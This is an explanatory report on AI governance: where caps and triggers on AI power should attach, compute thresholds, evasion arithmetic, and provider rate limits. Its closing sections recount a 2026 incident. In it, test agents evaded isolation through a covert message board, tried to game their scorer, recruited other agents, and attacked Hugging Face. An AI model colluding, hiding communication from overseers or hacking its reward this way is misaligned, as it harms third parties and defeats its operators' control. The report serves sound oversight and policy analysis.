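# Where limits on AI power should attach: agents, model weights, hardware, or the firms and people in charge

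## Background: agents, copies, weights and the people behind them

AI governance deals with what AI systems, and the people who build and use them, may do. Part of it concerns limits on AI power, such as how much money a system may spend, how much computing it may use, and how many copies of it may run at once. Every limit has to apply to something, as a fishing quota applies to a boat or a tax allowance to a person. A limit on AI power could apply to a running program, a file, a data center or a company. The thing it applies to is its *point of attachment*, and choosing one is harder for AI than for fishing, mostly because of how the software works.

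A rule can set a *cap*, which is a maximum nobody may exceed, or a *trigger*, which is a condition that brings someone under a legal duty. A firm that meets a trigger, for example by training a model with more than a set amount of computing, may carry on as long as it does its duty. The best-known numbers in AI law are triggers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) summarises one from the European Union's AI Act, under which a company that uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. The company may still train and sell the model.

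### Training once, running many times

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers arranged in a fixed structure. The *developer* (whoever trains the model, called the "provider" in the EU AI Act) runs a program that adjusts these numbers a little at a time, using a great deal of data, so that the model's outputs improve. The finished numbers are the model's *weights*. The first large training run, pre-training, produces a model that predicts text and does little else. Further rounds reward it for following instructions and for solving problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or code that comes with tests, as the law article *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes.

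Training produces a file of weights. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model. Running it, which engineers call inference, doesn't change the file. Each running copy is an *instance*, with its own task and its own working memory, which holds the conversation so far, the documents it has opened and its notes. Ten thousand instances can run from the same weights at once with no connection between them. *Training compute* is the total number of operations used to make the weights, and the developer performs them once. *Inference compute* is the computation needed to run the model, and it continues for as long as anyone uses it.

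Model weights are files, so they are easy to move. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download and run, a practice called *open weights*; the Chinese Qwen models are an example. Abilities can also spread through *distillation*, in which someone trains a smaller or cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model gains some of the stronger model's ability without anyone transferring the weights.

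An *agent* is one or more instances of a model joined to tools and instructions so that they can act, whereas a model alone can only answer. According to Arbel and colleagues, the instance receives the user's request along with a long "system" prompt written by the company behind the product, stored memories and directions for using its tools. It plans, takes a step, reads the result, adjusts the plan and repeats the process. The personal agents that became popular in 2026 have access to a computer and to the user's own accounts, including email and financial records, according to One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*.

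One set of weights can be used in many products. Amazon's Alexa currently runs on a custom build of Claude, the model family of the AI company Anthropic, and Claude is also the name of Anthropic's own assistant. Heim and Koessler use "model" for the weights and source code, and "system" for everything around them, such as the interface and any calls to other models. They note that regulators have not settled where a model ends and a system begins.

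### One request, dozens of agents

Arbel and colleagues open their article with a story set in 2030. A phone app offers to speed up a slow home internet connection, and the user taps "Yes". The agent, a future version of Claude, starts seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the network and others consult a service built on an OpenAI model. A cluster of small, cheap Qwen agents probes the router and surveys nearby access points, while Alexa coordinates with the group. The user sees none of these dozens of agents at work, and twenty minutes later hears that a 60% improvement is available. Three months later two FBI agents are at the door, because the home network has been running through a defence contractor's. By then the Qwen agents no longer exist.

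The story is fiction, but most of the technology in it can be bought. In February 2026 Perplexity, an AI search company, launched a product called Computer that routes parts of a single task to 19 models. Fortune (2026) listed Claude Opus 4.6 for coordination and coding, Google models for research, images and video, xAI's Grok for quick, light tasks, and an OpenAI model for recall over long documents. The user describes the result they want, and the software splits the work into tasks and subtasks. Techzine reported that it creates more sub-agents by itself when it runs into a problem. The set of models changes as Perplexity adds new ones, and users can also assign subtasks to particular models themselves, according to VentureBeat.

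A *sub-agent* is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its job. It works in its own context window, the text an instance can take in at once, and returns its result to the parent agent. Many sub-agents are started from a description that a person wrote beforehand. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) counted 450 of these descriptions across 131 software repositories, with a median of two and a maximum of 17 per repository. The number of running copies was not part of this count.

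In other designs, the parent agent creates its own sub-agents. *OpenSage* (2026) gives the parent a tool for doing this while it works. The parent supplies a task description, a list of sub-agents and a model for each, and the software clones the sub-agents and runs them in parallel. Those sub-agents can create sub-agents too. Of the 70 agent projects in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026), 21 had no means of starting child agents, and nine allowed several levels of nesting.

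Some agents already work in large groups. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5 can direct up to 100 sub-agents on one task, according to its maker. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng, Najt and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that 10,000 agents had worked together on one famous mathematics problem.

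### Why copies are unlike employees or subsidiaries

Most legal limits apply to people and companies, which are slow and expensive to multiply. Hiring a second accountant means paying another salary, and that person must first be trained. A developer that has already paid to train an AI model can run another instance from the same weights for little more than the cost of the computing.

Running a million instances at once still takes enough chips for a million instances, and chips are finite. But better organisation alone can make a given piece of work much cheaper. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, had an older and a newer design of agent swarm each build the database program SQLite from scratch. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) reports that the better-coordinated design achieved similar quality at a fraction of the cost.

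"Copy" can also mean several things. Arbel and colleagues point out that someone who duplicates an agent can take the weights alone, the weights and the system prompt, or the entire conversation up to that point. In *OpenSage*, the software can also clone an agent and then assign the clone a different model, so the two share an origin and instructions but run on different weights.

Copies can also pool what they find. In *EffGen* (2026), a software framework for agents built on small models, a setting determines whether a sub-agent works from its parent's memory or starts with a fresh one. A company can circulate a memo, but it cannot give a new hire a colleague's whole working memory. The sub-agents in *OpenSage* read a common long-term memory and post to a message board, and the software attaches new posts to whatever each agent reads next. The 1,000 agents that Zhang and colleagues describe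 worked from a shared database. Practitioners seem to have settled on shared storage quickly. Wroblewski (2026), in *Crazy Agent Scale*, passes on one builder's advice to keep the plan outside any agent's context window, where every agent can read, search and edit it.

Public records remain when a company dissolves or a person dies, but when an instance's process stops, only what somebody chose to log remains. Wroblewski's notes describe this as routine. A long-running agent that is running out of context passes its knowledge to a fresh one and shuts down, and the work continues. Some tools let a sub-agent keep a lasting memory directory, but *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* found no repository that stored one. An instance also has no fixed location, since a single conversation can move between chips in different data centres. Courts and regulators are used to defendants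 with a fixed location, so telling agents apart is a legal problem in its own right.

### Who physically controls what

Behind every agent stands a chain of people and firms, each with a hand on a different part of the equipment.

*Chip makers* decide what goes into a chip, and they or their distributors decide who gets it. Very few firms do this work. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced factories need. A chip's maker has much less say over it once it is in someone else's building.

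The *compute provider*, usually a cloud company, owns the chips and rents them out. It controls the building, the network and the electricity, and when the chips are in one facility, it can cut power to all of them from a single point. It also knows who its customers are. Heim and Koessler add that the provider can verify how much computing a customer used without the customer disclosing proprietary details.

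A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own or rented machines and sells access over the internet can refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model altogether. If it publishes the weights, it cannot block the use of downloaded copies or withdraw them.

A *deployer* puts a model or agent to work in a product or business. It writes the system prompt, picks the tools, issues the passwords and payment details the agent will use, and decides which records to keep. Perplexity, the deployer of Computer, depends on several developers, any of which could cut off its own model and leave the others running.

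The *user* makes the request and gives the agent access to their own accounts. Users can review each step, approve changes or stop the agent, but Arbel and colleagues observe that in practice most software engineers let the agent finish and step in only if the result is bad. The person or firm on whose behalf an agent acts is its *principal*. That is often the user, but when a customer uses a shop's customer-service agent, the principal is the shop.

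One company can occupy several of these positions. Amazon rents out computing power and also deploys Alexa, which runs on a model that Anthropic trained. A legal duty on "the deployer" may therefore apply to a firm that also provides computing power, or to a two-person start-up that has no chips or weights of its own.

### FLOP and FLOP/s

Rules about computing depend on a unit called the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures its speed. The two relate as litres do to litres per minute, and *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes them as a stock and a flow.

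Heim and Koessler give a worked example using Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip rated at 312 teraFLOP/s, or 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that rate, reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take roughly 53,000 chip-weeks, or 5,300 chips running for ten weeks. Real training runs need more chip-weeks because chips never sustain their rated speed.

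A rule can limit total computation, which suits training because a training run ends, or computing speed, which suits a data centre or a model that runs all day. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a proposal to halt the development of the most powerful systems, would limit training a model to 10^27 FLOP and running one to 10^20 FLOP/s. A cluster working at 10^20 FLOP/s would reach 10^27 FLOP in ten million seconds, a little under four months. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, also used both measures, with one reporting threshold for the operations in a training run and another for the speed of a computing cluster.

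Some writers use FLOPS for the speed of computation, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) does, while others use FLOPs, with a small s, as a plural for the amount. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) found that many technical papers used the two interchangeably. The confusion also appears in policy writing such as *AI Sovereignty*, which explains stock and flow and then, in the same passage, lists "zettaFLOPS/day" as a measure of performance. That literally means operations per second per day.

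This kind of mistake in a legal text could leave the rule applying to no one. If the EU's threshold were written as 10^25 FLOP/s, a firm would need about 32 billion A100s to reach it, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Newer chips are several times faster than an A100, but they would have to be about 1,600 times faster for all of those chips together to reach the threshold. When a policy document gives a number in FLOPS, readers should check whether it means the total computation in a training run or the speed of a machine before relying on it.

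### Four places to attach a limit

A limit on AI power can attach to four things, and the choice affects whether the limit survives copying, whether anyone can measure the quantity it restricts, and whether anyone can enforce it. The limit can attach to an agent, as when a company allows its purchasing agent to spend $500 a day. It can attach to a set of weights, and then it covers every instance run from that file. It can attach to hardware, meaning the chips and data centres on which all models are trained and run. Or it can attach to the firm or person in control, in which case somebody has to add up everything under common control before comparing the total with the limit, a step called *aggregation*.

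## Stating the limit and the tests it must pass

The drafter of a limit first has to name the harm it should prevent, then pick a quantity that rises and falls with that harm. The choice among agents, weights, hardware and firms comes after that.

If a company fears that its purchasing agents will empty a bank account, the limit should be on dollars spent per day. For a public agency that fears a flood of machine-written comments, it should be on the number of copies running, because each one costs so little to run. A hospital that fears an agent will leak patient records should limit access, meaning which systems the agent can read and where it can send data. A limit on computing suits harms that grow with the amount of work an AI does, such as a search for weaknesses across thousands of networks. Lawmakers also use computing as a rough guide to how capable a model is.

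SB 53, California's 2025 law on developers of the most advanced models, follows this order. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines the harm, a "catastrophic risk," as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The harm counts only if the model gave expert help with a weapon such as a biological one, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Nobody can measure that risk before a model exists, so the law sets a threshold of more than 10^26 operations of training compute, which a developer can estimate in advance. The duties then fall on the developer.

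The quantity a law measures is only a proxy for the harm, and it can fail to track that harm. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, advise drafters to choose a quantity that fits the law's aim. A law meant to spare start-ups can count employees or revenue. A law meant to prevent misuse of dangerous abilities should use the results of tests for those abilities, and for a law meant to prevent disruption across society, the number of users is a better guide. The EU's threshold counts the computing used in training but not in inference, as *Beyond Training* (2026) points out, so the number is the same whether ten instances are running or ten million. US limits on selling advanced chips to China had a comparable gap, because Chinese developers could rent the chips in data centres abroad. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on this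 in November 2026, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

### Caps and triggers

Most AI laws in force use triggers. A developer that crosses SB 53's threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases the model, and must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If the developer and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million the year before, it must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. None of these duties stops a developer from training a model ten times as large the next month. The provisions of New York's RAISE Act on the risks of models that developers use internally are nearly identical to SB 53's, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026).

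Caps on computing exist mainly in proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for controlling AI through international agreements and found that only four gave numbers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would prohibit training above 10^25 operations, the same figure the EU uses as a trigger. *Keep the Future Human* would ban training above 10^27 operations and require a licence from 10^25. A reader who sees 10^25 in a policy document therefore has to check whether it is a cap or a trigger.

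A cap needs a better measure than a trigger does, because a cap set too low stops a harmless developer's work, while a trigger set too low only adds some paperwork and testing. Bommasani and colleagues think training compute functions best, if at all, as a cheap first filter for finding developers who may deserve a closer look, which is what a trigger does. Evading a cap also brings a larger reward, because the evader obtains what the law forbids instead of just avoiding some reports.

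### Four tests

In the *copying test*, the drafter asks whether anyone can escape the limit by splitting activity across more units. A cap of $1,000 a day on each agent fails if adding a second agent allows another $1,000. Triggers have the same weakness, since a developer could stop training just below the line and do the rest later as a separate project. SB 53 prevents this by counting any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification towards the total. Finance and tax law have long had rules against this kind of splitting.

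The *coordination test* deals with separate units that act as one. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) gives the example of an agent that directs others, including one that collects market news and company filings and another that runs code to look for trends. Together they can do financial analysis, which none of them can do alone, so a check of each agent's abilities would miss it. Limits on access have the same problem. If one agent can read patient records but cannot send email, and a second can send email but cannot read the records, the pair can leak the records once they can exchange messages. Adding up a quantity across agents can't solve this, so the drafter has to look at the group's combined permissions.

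To pass the *measurement test*, a limit must use a quantity that someone can determine, preferably someone other than the party it restricts. Bommasani and colleagues consider when the quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but nobody knows how many people will use a model until after its release, which is too late for a rule about training data. They also warn, citing New York's experience with an earlier AI policy, that a law may achieve little if firms decide for themselves whether it covers them. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to consider nearly the same factors each year when it recommends changes to the law's definitions.

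The compute figures that regulators now use are hard for outsiders to check. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU, the US and the UK all rely on figures that developers report themselves, and none has an independent technical means of verifying them. Splitting computing power across smaller facilities also makes it harder to measure. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can usually find an undisguised facility with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but one with the power of 100 fits in a shipping container and looks unremarkable from outside.

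Another problem with counting agents is deciding what one agent is. Arbel and colleagues ask whether Claude and its seventeen copies, in their story of the slow home network, are one agent, since all began identical, or eighteen, since each has its own task and memory. Under a cap of $1,000 per agent, the household could spend $1,000 in the first case and $18,000 in the second.

The *enforcement test* is whether there is someone or something to order, fine or switch off. An operator can switch off an agent, but a court cannot usefully fine one that owns nothing or no longer exists. A person or firm can pay a fine, although Arbel and colleagues note that the principal may be outside the court's jurisdiction, dead, unable to pay or hard to find. Nobody can fine a file of weights, so a limit on weights depends on whoever holds the file, which could be anyone once a developer publishes it.

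### What it costs to get round a cap

The copying test comes down to simple arithmetic. Let *c* be the cap on each unit, *n* the number of units and *k* the cost of each extra unit. Then:

- total reach = *n* × *c*
- cost of evasion = *n* × *k*

Suppose a rule lets each agent spend up to $1,000 a day, and starting an agent costs 10 cents. An operator who wants to spend $1 million a day can start 1,000 agents for $100. The cap still limits how much a malfunctioning agent can spend, but it hardly restrains the operator.

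A drafter might respond by lowering the cap. To reach a total of *T*, the operator needs *T*/*c* agents and pays *k* × *T*/*c* for them, so halving the cap doubles the cost of evasion. With a target of $1 million a day and 10 cents per agent, the figures are:

| Cap per agent per day | Agents needed | Cost of starting them |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1,000 | $100 |
| $100 | 10,000 | $1,000 |
| $10 | 100,000 | $10,000 |
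| $1 | 1,000,000 | $100,000 |

Even in the last row, the operator pays a tenth of one day's spending, while an honest user with a single agent can no longer use that agent to buy a sandwich. The table leaves out the computing that agents use as they run.

A cap on each unit therefore binds only if units are scarce, so that *k* is high, or if someone adds up the units under one controller. How high *k* must be depends on what an extra unit is worth. If the operator makes a 2% profit on what its agents spend, each extra agent earns $20 a day. Adding agents would then be profitable unless running each one cost at least $20 a day, 200 times the 10 cents it took to start one.

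To prevent *Sybil attacks*, in which one party poses as many, online services have for years tried to make accounts scarce, usually by requiring something costly with each one, such as a phone number. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that registers four identities and has three of them vouch for the fourth. In *Identity Amortization* (2026), Maleki, Sainz and colleagues calculate how much protection is lost when several identities can share the costly item. Suppose a phone number costs $5 and each agent costs another 10 cents. A designer who assumes one number per agent will put *k*, the cost per agent, at $5.10, which makes 1,000 agents cost $5,100. If each number can register ten agents, the operator needs only 100 numbers and pays $600.

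This mistake is easy to make with real services. Using published prices for phone verification, Maleki and colleagues found that estimates per account overstated an attacker's costs by 1.6 to 4.3 times. They also modelled Tor, a network that hides its users' locations by passing their traffic through many relays. Tor limits how many relays can share a network address, and in 2023 it raised the limit from two to eight. In the model, this cut the cost of controlling a quarter of the directories for Tor's hidden sites by between 8% and 72%, depending on how expensive addresses are compared with relays. A strict enough limit on sharing works better than making the shared item more expensive. The limit costs an honest participant with one identity nothing, whereas a price increase would fall entirely on that participant's one identity while an attacker could spread it over many.

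Agents make the problem worse because an attacker can start thousands of them at almost no cost. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) presents a design for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain together, and proves that each extra identity adds only a bounded amount of influence. Total influence still grows with the number of identities. The design makes new identities wait before they gain influence, but a patient attacker can wait. The paper recommends further measures, including limits on how fast anyone can create identities and a registration cost for each operator.

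Charging or limiting the operator removes *n* from the calculation. If $1,000 a day covers everything one controller runs, a thousand agents share $1,000. To get around the cap, the operator has to create false controllers, so *k* becomes the price of a shell company or a stolen identity. Arbel and colleagues write that starting a new instance is millions of times easier than obtaining either. If a false controller cost $500, reaching $1 million a day would cost $500,000 instead of $100.

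A limit on each controller only works if someone knows who the controllers are. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*. If those people ran all the agents, they averaged about 88 each, so a cap on each agent would have allowed the average person about 88 times the capped amount. If they didn't, nobody knows whose limit the remaining agents should count against. Technical standards for agents on blockchains don't help, since *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) found none that guarantees that two agents are separate entities.

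### Counting strangers as one

A limit can also count too many agents together. If two strangers run the same open model at home, a limit on the weights treats their agents as one unit. If 1,000 unrelated households share a cap of $1,000 a day on the weights, each gets $1 a day on average, and one heavy user can exhaust the allowance for everyone else. A rule that treats a data centre as a single operator does the same to the thousands of customers who rent space there.

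A limit can thus count one controller as many, which gives that controller *n* × *c* instead of the intended *c*, or count many controllers as one, which leaves each with about *c*/*n*. Treating strangers as one controller might produce some pointless reporting under a trigger, but under a cap it can stop people from using their own software because of what a stranger did.

Drafters cannot avoid both errors by checking how alike the agents are. The Claudes in the story run on the same weights and work for one household, but two strangers' copies of Qwen also run on the same weights, and Perplexity's Computer uses 19 different models for one user. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) addresses a similar problem in weighing evidence from AI agents. Identical reports can come from independent observations, and very different reports can be reworkings of a single observation. The paper proves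 that no method can always distinguish these cases using only the reports.

Limits on power require knowing who controls each agent, and that information is missing. For companies, SB 53 already defines common control, counting one company as another's affiliate if either controls the other or the same party controls both, directly or through intermediaries. Applied to agents, this definition would count the household's Claudes together and the two strangers separately. A regulator could apply it only with a record of who started each agent and for whom. An open model on a home computer creates no such record unless the owner chooses to keep one.

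## Limiting each agent: budgets, permissions and rate limits

Anyone who runs agents can limit them without help from a regulator, because the software that starts an agent can also count what it uses and stop it. They can limit how much text the agent processes, how long it runs, how much money it spends, which systems it can reach and how many other agents it can start.

### Budgets, cards and permissions

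Models read and write text in *tokens*, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and developers usually charge by the token. A *token budget* is the maximum number of tokens an agent may use on a task. The program around the model adds up the tokens after each step and ends the run when the total reaches the budget. A time budget ends the run after a set amount of time.

To limit spending, an operator can give the agent its own payment card with a daily maximum, and the card issuer will refuse any purchase that would exceed it. This is much safer than writing "spend no more than $500" in the agent's instructions, which the model can misread or ignore.

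An agent's *permission scope* is the set of actions that its passwords and keys allow. A scheduling agent might be able to read a calendar but not delete entries. Permission scopes are useful for preventing harms that a single action can cause, such as leaking a patient's records, because a budget would only limit how often the agent could take that action.

Sub-agents should share their parent's budget instead of each getting a new one. Suppose an agent may start ten sub-agents, each of those may start ten more, and each of those another ten. One request can then produce 1,110 sub-agents (10 + 100 + 1,000). If each gets its own budget of 100,000 tokens, together they can use 111 million. If they all draw on the parent's 100,000 tokens, total use stays within that limit however many sub-agents there are. Sharing a budget is aggregation on a small scale, and it is easy here because the same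 software starts every sub-agent and records which parent requested it.

### What a limit on one agent catches

An agent that gets an error may try again, and so may the software library it uses. OpenAI's developer guide *Rate limits* warns that nested retry loops can multiply requests. If an agent makes five attempts and the library turns each into three, one failing request becomes 15, and ten sub-agents with the same fault send 150. A token budget stops the loop after a set number of tokens, even if nobody has diagnosed the fault.

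Limits also reduce the damage from theft. Someone who steals the details of a card with a $500 daily maximum can take at most $500 a day until the owner notices. Narrow permissions limit the harm from a stolen key, since the thief can only do what the agent could do.

These limits pass the measurement test better than anything a regulator now uses. Companies that sell access to models already count tokens to bill customers. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a system that counts output tokens as the model produces them and includes in each reply the number of tokens and requests the customer has left. Customers can also look up their limits automatically through Anthropic's *Rate Limits API*. Enforcement is simple too. A customer who reaches a hard spending limit gets an error, and, according to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits*, retrying won't restore access until someone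 deals with the limit.

### Why providers limit the account

The companies that sell access to models mostly apply their own limits to the customer, though they could have applied them to each agent or each *API key*, the password-like code that a program sends with its requests.

Anthropic applies its limits to a customer's whole account, which it calls an organization. At the end of 2026 its regular tiers capped an organization's monthly spending at between $500 and $200,000, and larger customers negotiated their own terms. A customer can divide its organization into workspaces and give each a lower limit, but the organization's limit applies even if the workspace limits add up to more. If the organization may send 40,000 tokens a minute, two workspaces with limits of 30,000 each still can't send more than 40,000 between them.

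OpenAI also sets its limits at the organization and project level, "not user level", according to its guide. It advises customers who build products on its models to set caps for each of their own users. Google limits use of its Gemini models by project, regardless of how many keys the project has. In the companies' products for large employers, limits can be set closer to the individual. Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise Admin API reference guide* describes a queue in which members of an organization ask for higher spending limits.

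A user's post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini API*, shows why the key would be a poor place to attach a rate limit. The user had a job that would take four to five days at 60 free requests a minute, so they created 15 keys and ran them in parallel to finish in a few hours. Google's system returned an error because it counted all 15 keys against one project. If the limit had applied to each key separately, the plan would have worked for free.

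Limits on projects have the same weakness. A reply to another forum question, *Are the Gemini API limits per project/account or per key?*, recommends creating separate projects, each with its own quota. But Google also limits the number of projects, and *Project limits & api keys for vertex & gemini* reports a maximum of ten, which Google can raise on request. A customer at that maximum could therefore have up to ten times the quota of a single project. AWS's *Rate limits and quotas* describes a similar arrangement for customers who buy Claude through Amazon, with entry-level limits for each workspace.

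The providers seem to have run into the copying problem in their ordinary business and moved their limits to something customers can't create freely. Their choice is a weaker guide to how high a limit on AI power should be, because they have other aims. OpenAI says its limits are meant to prevent abuse, share access fairly and manage the load on its servers, and Google's spending limits guard against unexpected charges. A provider also earns more when customers use more, and OpenAI moves customers to higher tiers automatically as they spend.

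Anthropic's rate limits exclude most tokens that a model reads from a cache, a store of recently processed text. A customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute can therefore process 10 million if 80% come from the cache. A thousand copies of one agent can benefit more from this than a thousand different agents, because the copies begin with the same long instructions.

OpenAI also advises customers using more than 1 million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about an hour and a half, which gives someone time to notice a sudden swarm of agents. Anthropic has a similar limit on growth. It also limits each organization to 300 requests a minute for creating agents, sessions and environments on its service for running agents. This is the closest thing in these documents to a cap on copying, but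 it still allows 432,000 requests a day.

An account limit covers only what one provider sells to one account. Perplexity's Computer uses models from several companies, so no single provider records its total use. A developer that runs its own models on its own machines has no outside provider to limit it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several of its models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit known flaws in software. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities. It started tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and budget, and intended them to work in isolation from one another. Some of them found a way to communicate, and a large group then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets.

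Two reports came out in August, one from OpenAI and one by three outside investigators. Two of the investigators came from METR, which tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 records of agents' work. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that used an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

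The group formed quickly, with 53 agents posting 1,188 messages within three hours of the first message on the board. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours. More than 90% of them soon joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents looked for a general way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that search.

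The agents had separate budgets but shared work. The agent that started the board had spent hours on its task when another agent appeared with the same task and a much larger budget left. The first agent compressed its notes and passed them to the newcomer, which became one of the board's main organisers and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents taken by Wijk and colleagues, nine had received work that traced back to the newcomer.

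The organiser also appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that might ruin their own tasks. Even an agent with a very large budget agreed to end its run early after others urged it to, writing in its reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Other agents arranged for information to reach the board after they had stopped running, so an agent could still contribute after its budget ran out.

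None of this required an agent to start a sub-agent, so a cap on sub-agents would not have applied. Permissions on each agent didn't prevent it either, because the agents posted their messages through a service they needed for installing software, using only the permissions that installation required. A reviewer who checked one agent's permissions would have had little reason to object, because the problem was that many agents could write to a place that others could read.

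OpenAI traces the habit to training. It trains its models to work together through an official tool that lets one model start a small number of sub-agents. In rare cases, models also learned to use improvised channels when the tool was off, and training rewarded them for it. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models involved had tended to create such boards since at least May. Similar boards have appeared in incidents with other companies' agents.

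The two reports differ on motive. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI describes agents that were looking for solutions to their tasks. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because most agents gave both reasons. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 gave information about the scorer or access to it as a reason, and 89 also gave task solutions or records of earlier attempts. Helping other agents was a reason for 21 of them. When the investigators' software picked one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for 30%. AI agents did this sorting, and the investigators didn't have time to check it carefully.

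On either account, the agents were trying to get a better test result, and no operator had decided to evade a limit. The calculation of how a cap can be evaded is based on someone adding agents to get more than the cap allows. At OpenAI, the agents were already running for another purpose and combined their efforts without anyone planning it.

It is less certain how much the cooperation achieved. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent probably couldn't have reached, even with a very long run. But the group never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period they studied. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they spent much of their effort trying to defeat a check that OpenAI hadn't implemented. They also duplicated work and got into conflicts. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds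 for objections and went ahead when none came.

The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and they warn that those agents may have made the group look better coordinated than it was. The message count is more reliable because it comes from a copy of the board.

Individual budgets probably didn't end the episode. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that the analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect an outside process stopped them. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved, and it later paused other work.

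### Smaller budgets and the cost of handing over

The test also gave rough evidence about budgets, because OpenAI had given agents different reasoning budgets, some far above what its products offer. Agents with larger budgets were more likely to take part in the board. OpenAI attributes this to their longer runs, which gave them more time to probe their surroundings and find it. Smaller budgets would therefore probably have kept some agents off the board. The comparison doesn't show what a group can do once its members have found each other and divided up the work.

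That depends on the cost of handing work over. Let *W* be the tokens a job needs, *b* each agent's budget, and *h* the tokens an agent spends reading its predecessor's notes and writing its own. Each agent contributes *b* − *h* tokens of useful work, so the job takes *W*/(*b* − *h*) agents, rounded up. For a job of 50 million tokens and a handover cost of 1 million, the figures are:

| Budget per agent | Agents needed | Tokens used in all |
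|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 6 | 56 million |
| 5 million | 13 | 63 million |
| 2 million | 50 | 100 million |
| 1.2 million | 250 | 300 million |
| 1 million | no number is enough | – |

Cutting the budget from 10 million to 5 million tokens hardly affects the group. Cuts start to matter when the budget is close to *h*, the number of tokens each handover uses, but by then an honest user's single agent can't finish any job that needs more than 1.2 million tokens. Shared memory and good notes reduce *h*, which weakens the protection that small budgets give. When the job splits into separate pieces, such as checking a thousand websites, *h* is close to zero and the budget limits the group very little.

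An account limit, by contrast, covers all the agents together. The METR and Redwood investigators ran large trees of sub-agents on OpenAI's models to analyse the records. OpenAI first limited the whole team to 40 million tokens a minute, however they divided the work. It then raised the limit to 180 million and later to 400 million, which let the investigators work much faster. OpenAI could change the limit whenever it chose.

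### Limits that were never meant to cap the total

Engineers who set budgets for individual agents may not intend them to cap total power. In the ExploitGym test, OpenAI varied the reasoning budgets to measure the models' greatest ability, and the budgets served that purpose. It relied on isolation to keep the agents apart, and the isolation failed.

The defence succeeds when one agent acting alone causes the harm, for example through a mistaken purchase or a program stuck in a loop. It also succeeds when another limit covers the combined total for all the agents. That limit is better set for the whole organization, because Anthropic's documentation says a spending limit on the default workspace may miss some usage, including sessions on Anthropic's service for running agents, while the organization's limit counts all of it.

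The defence fails when someone treats the individual limits as proof that a large group of agents is safe. A test of one agent with a fixed budget doesn't show what 10,000 such agents can do if they can leave notes for each other.

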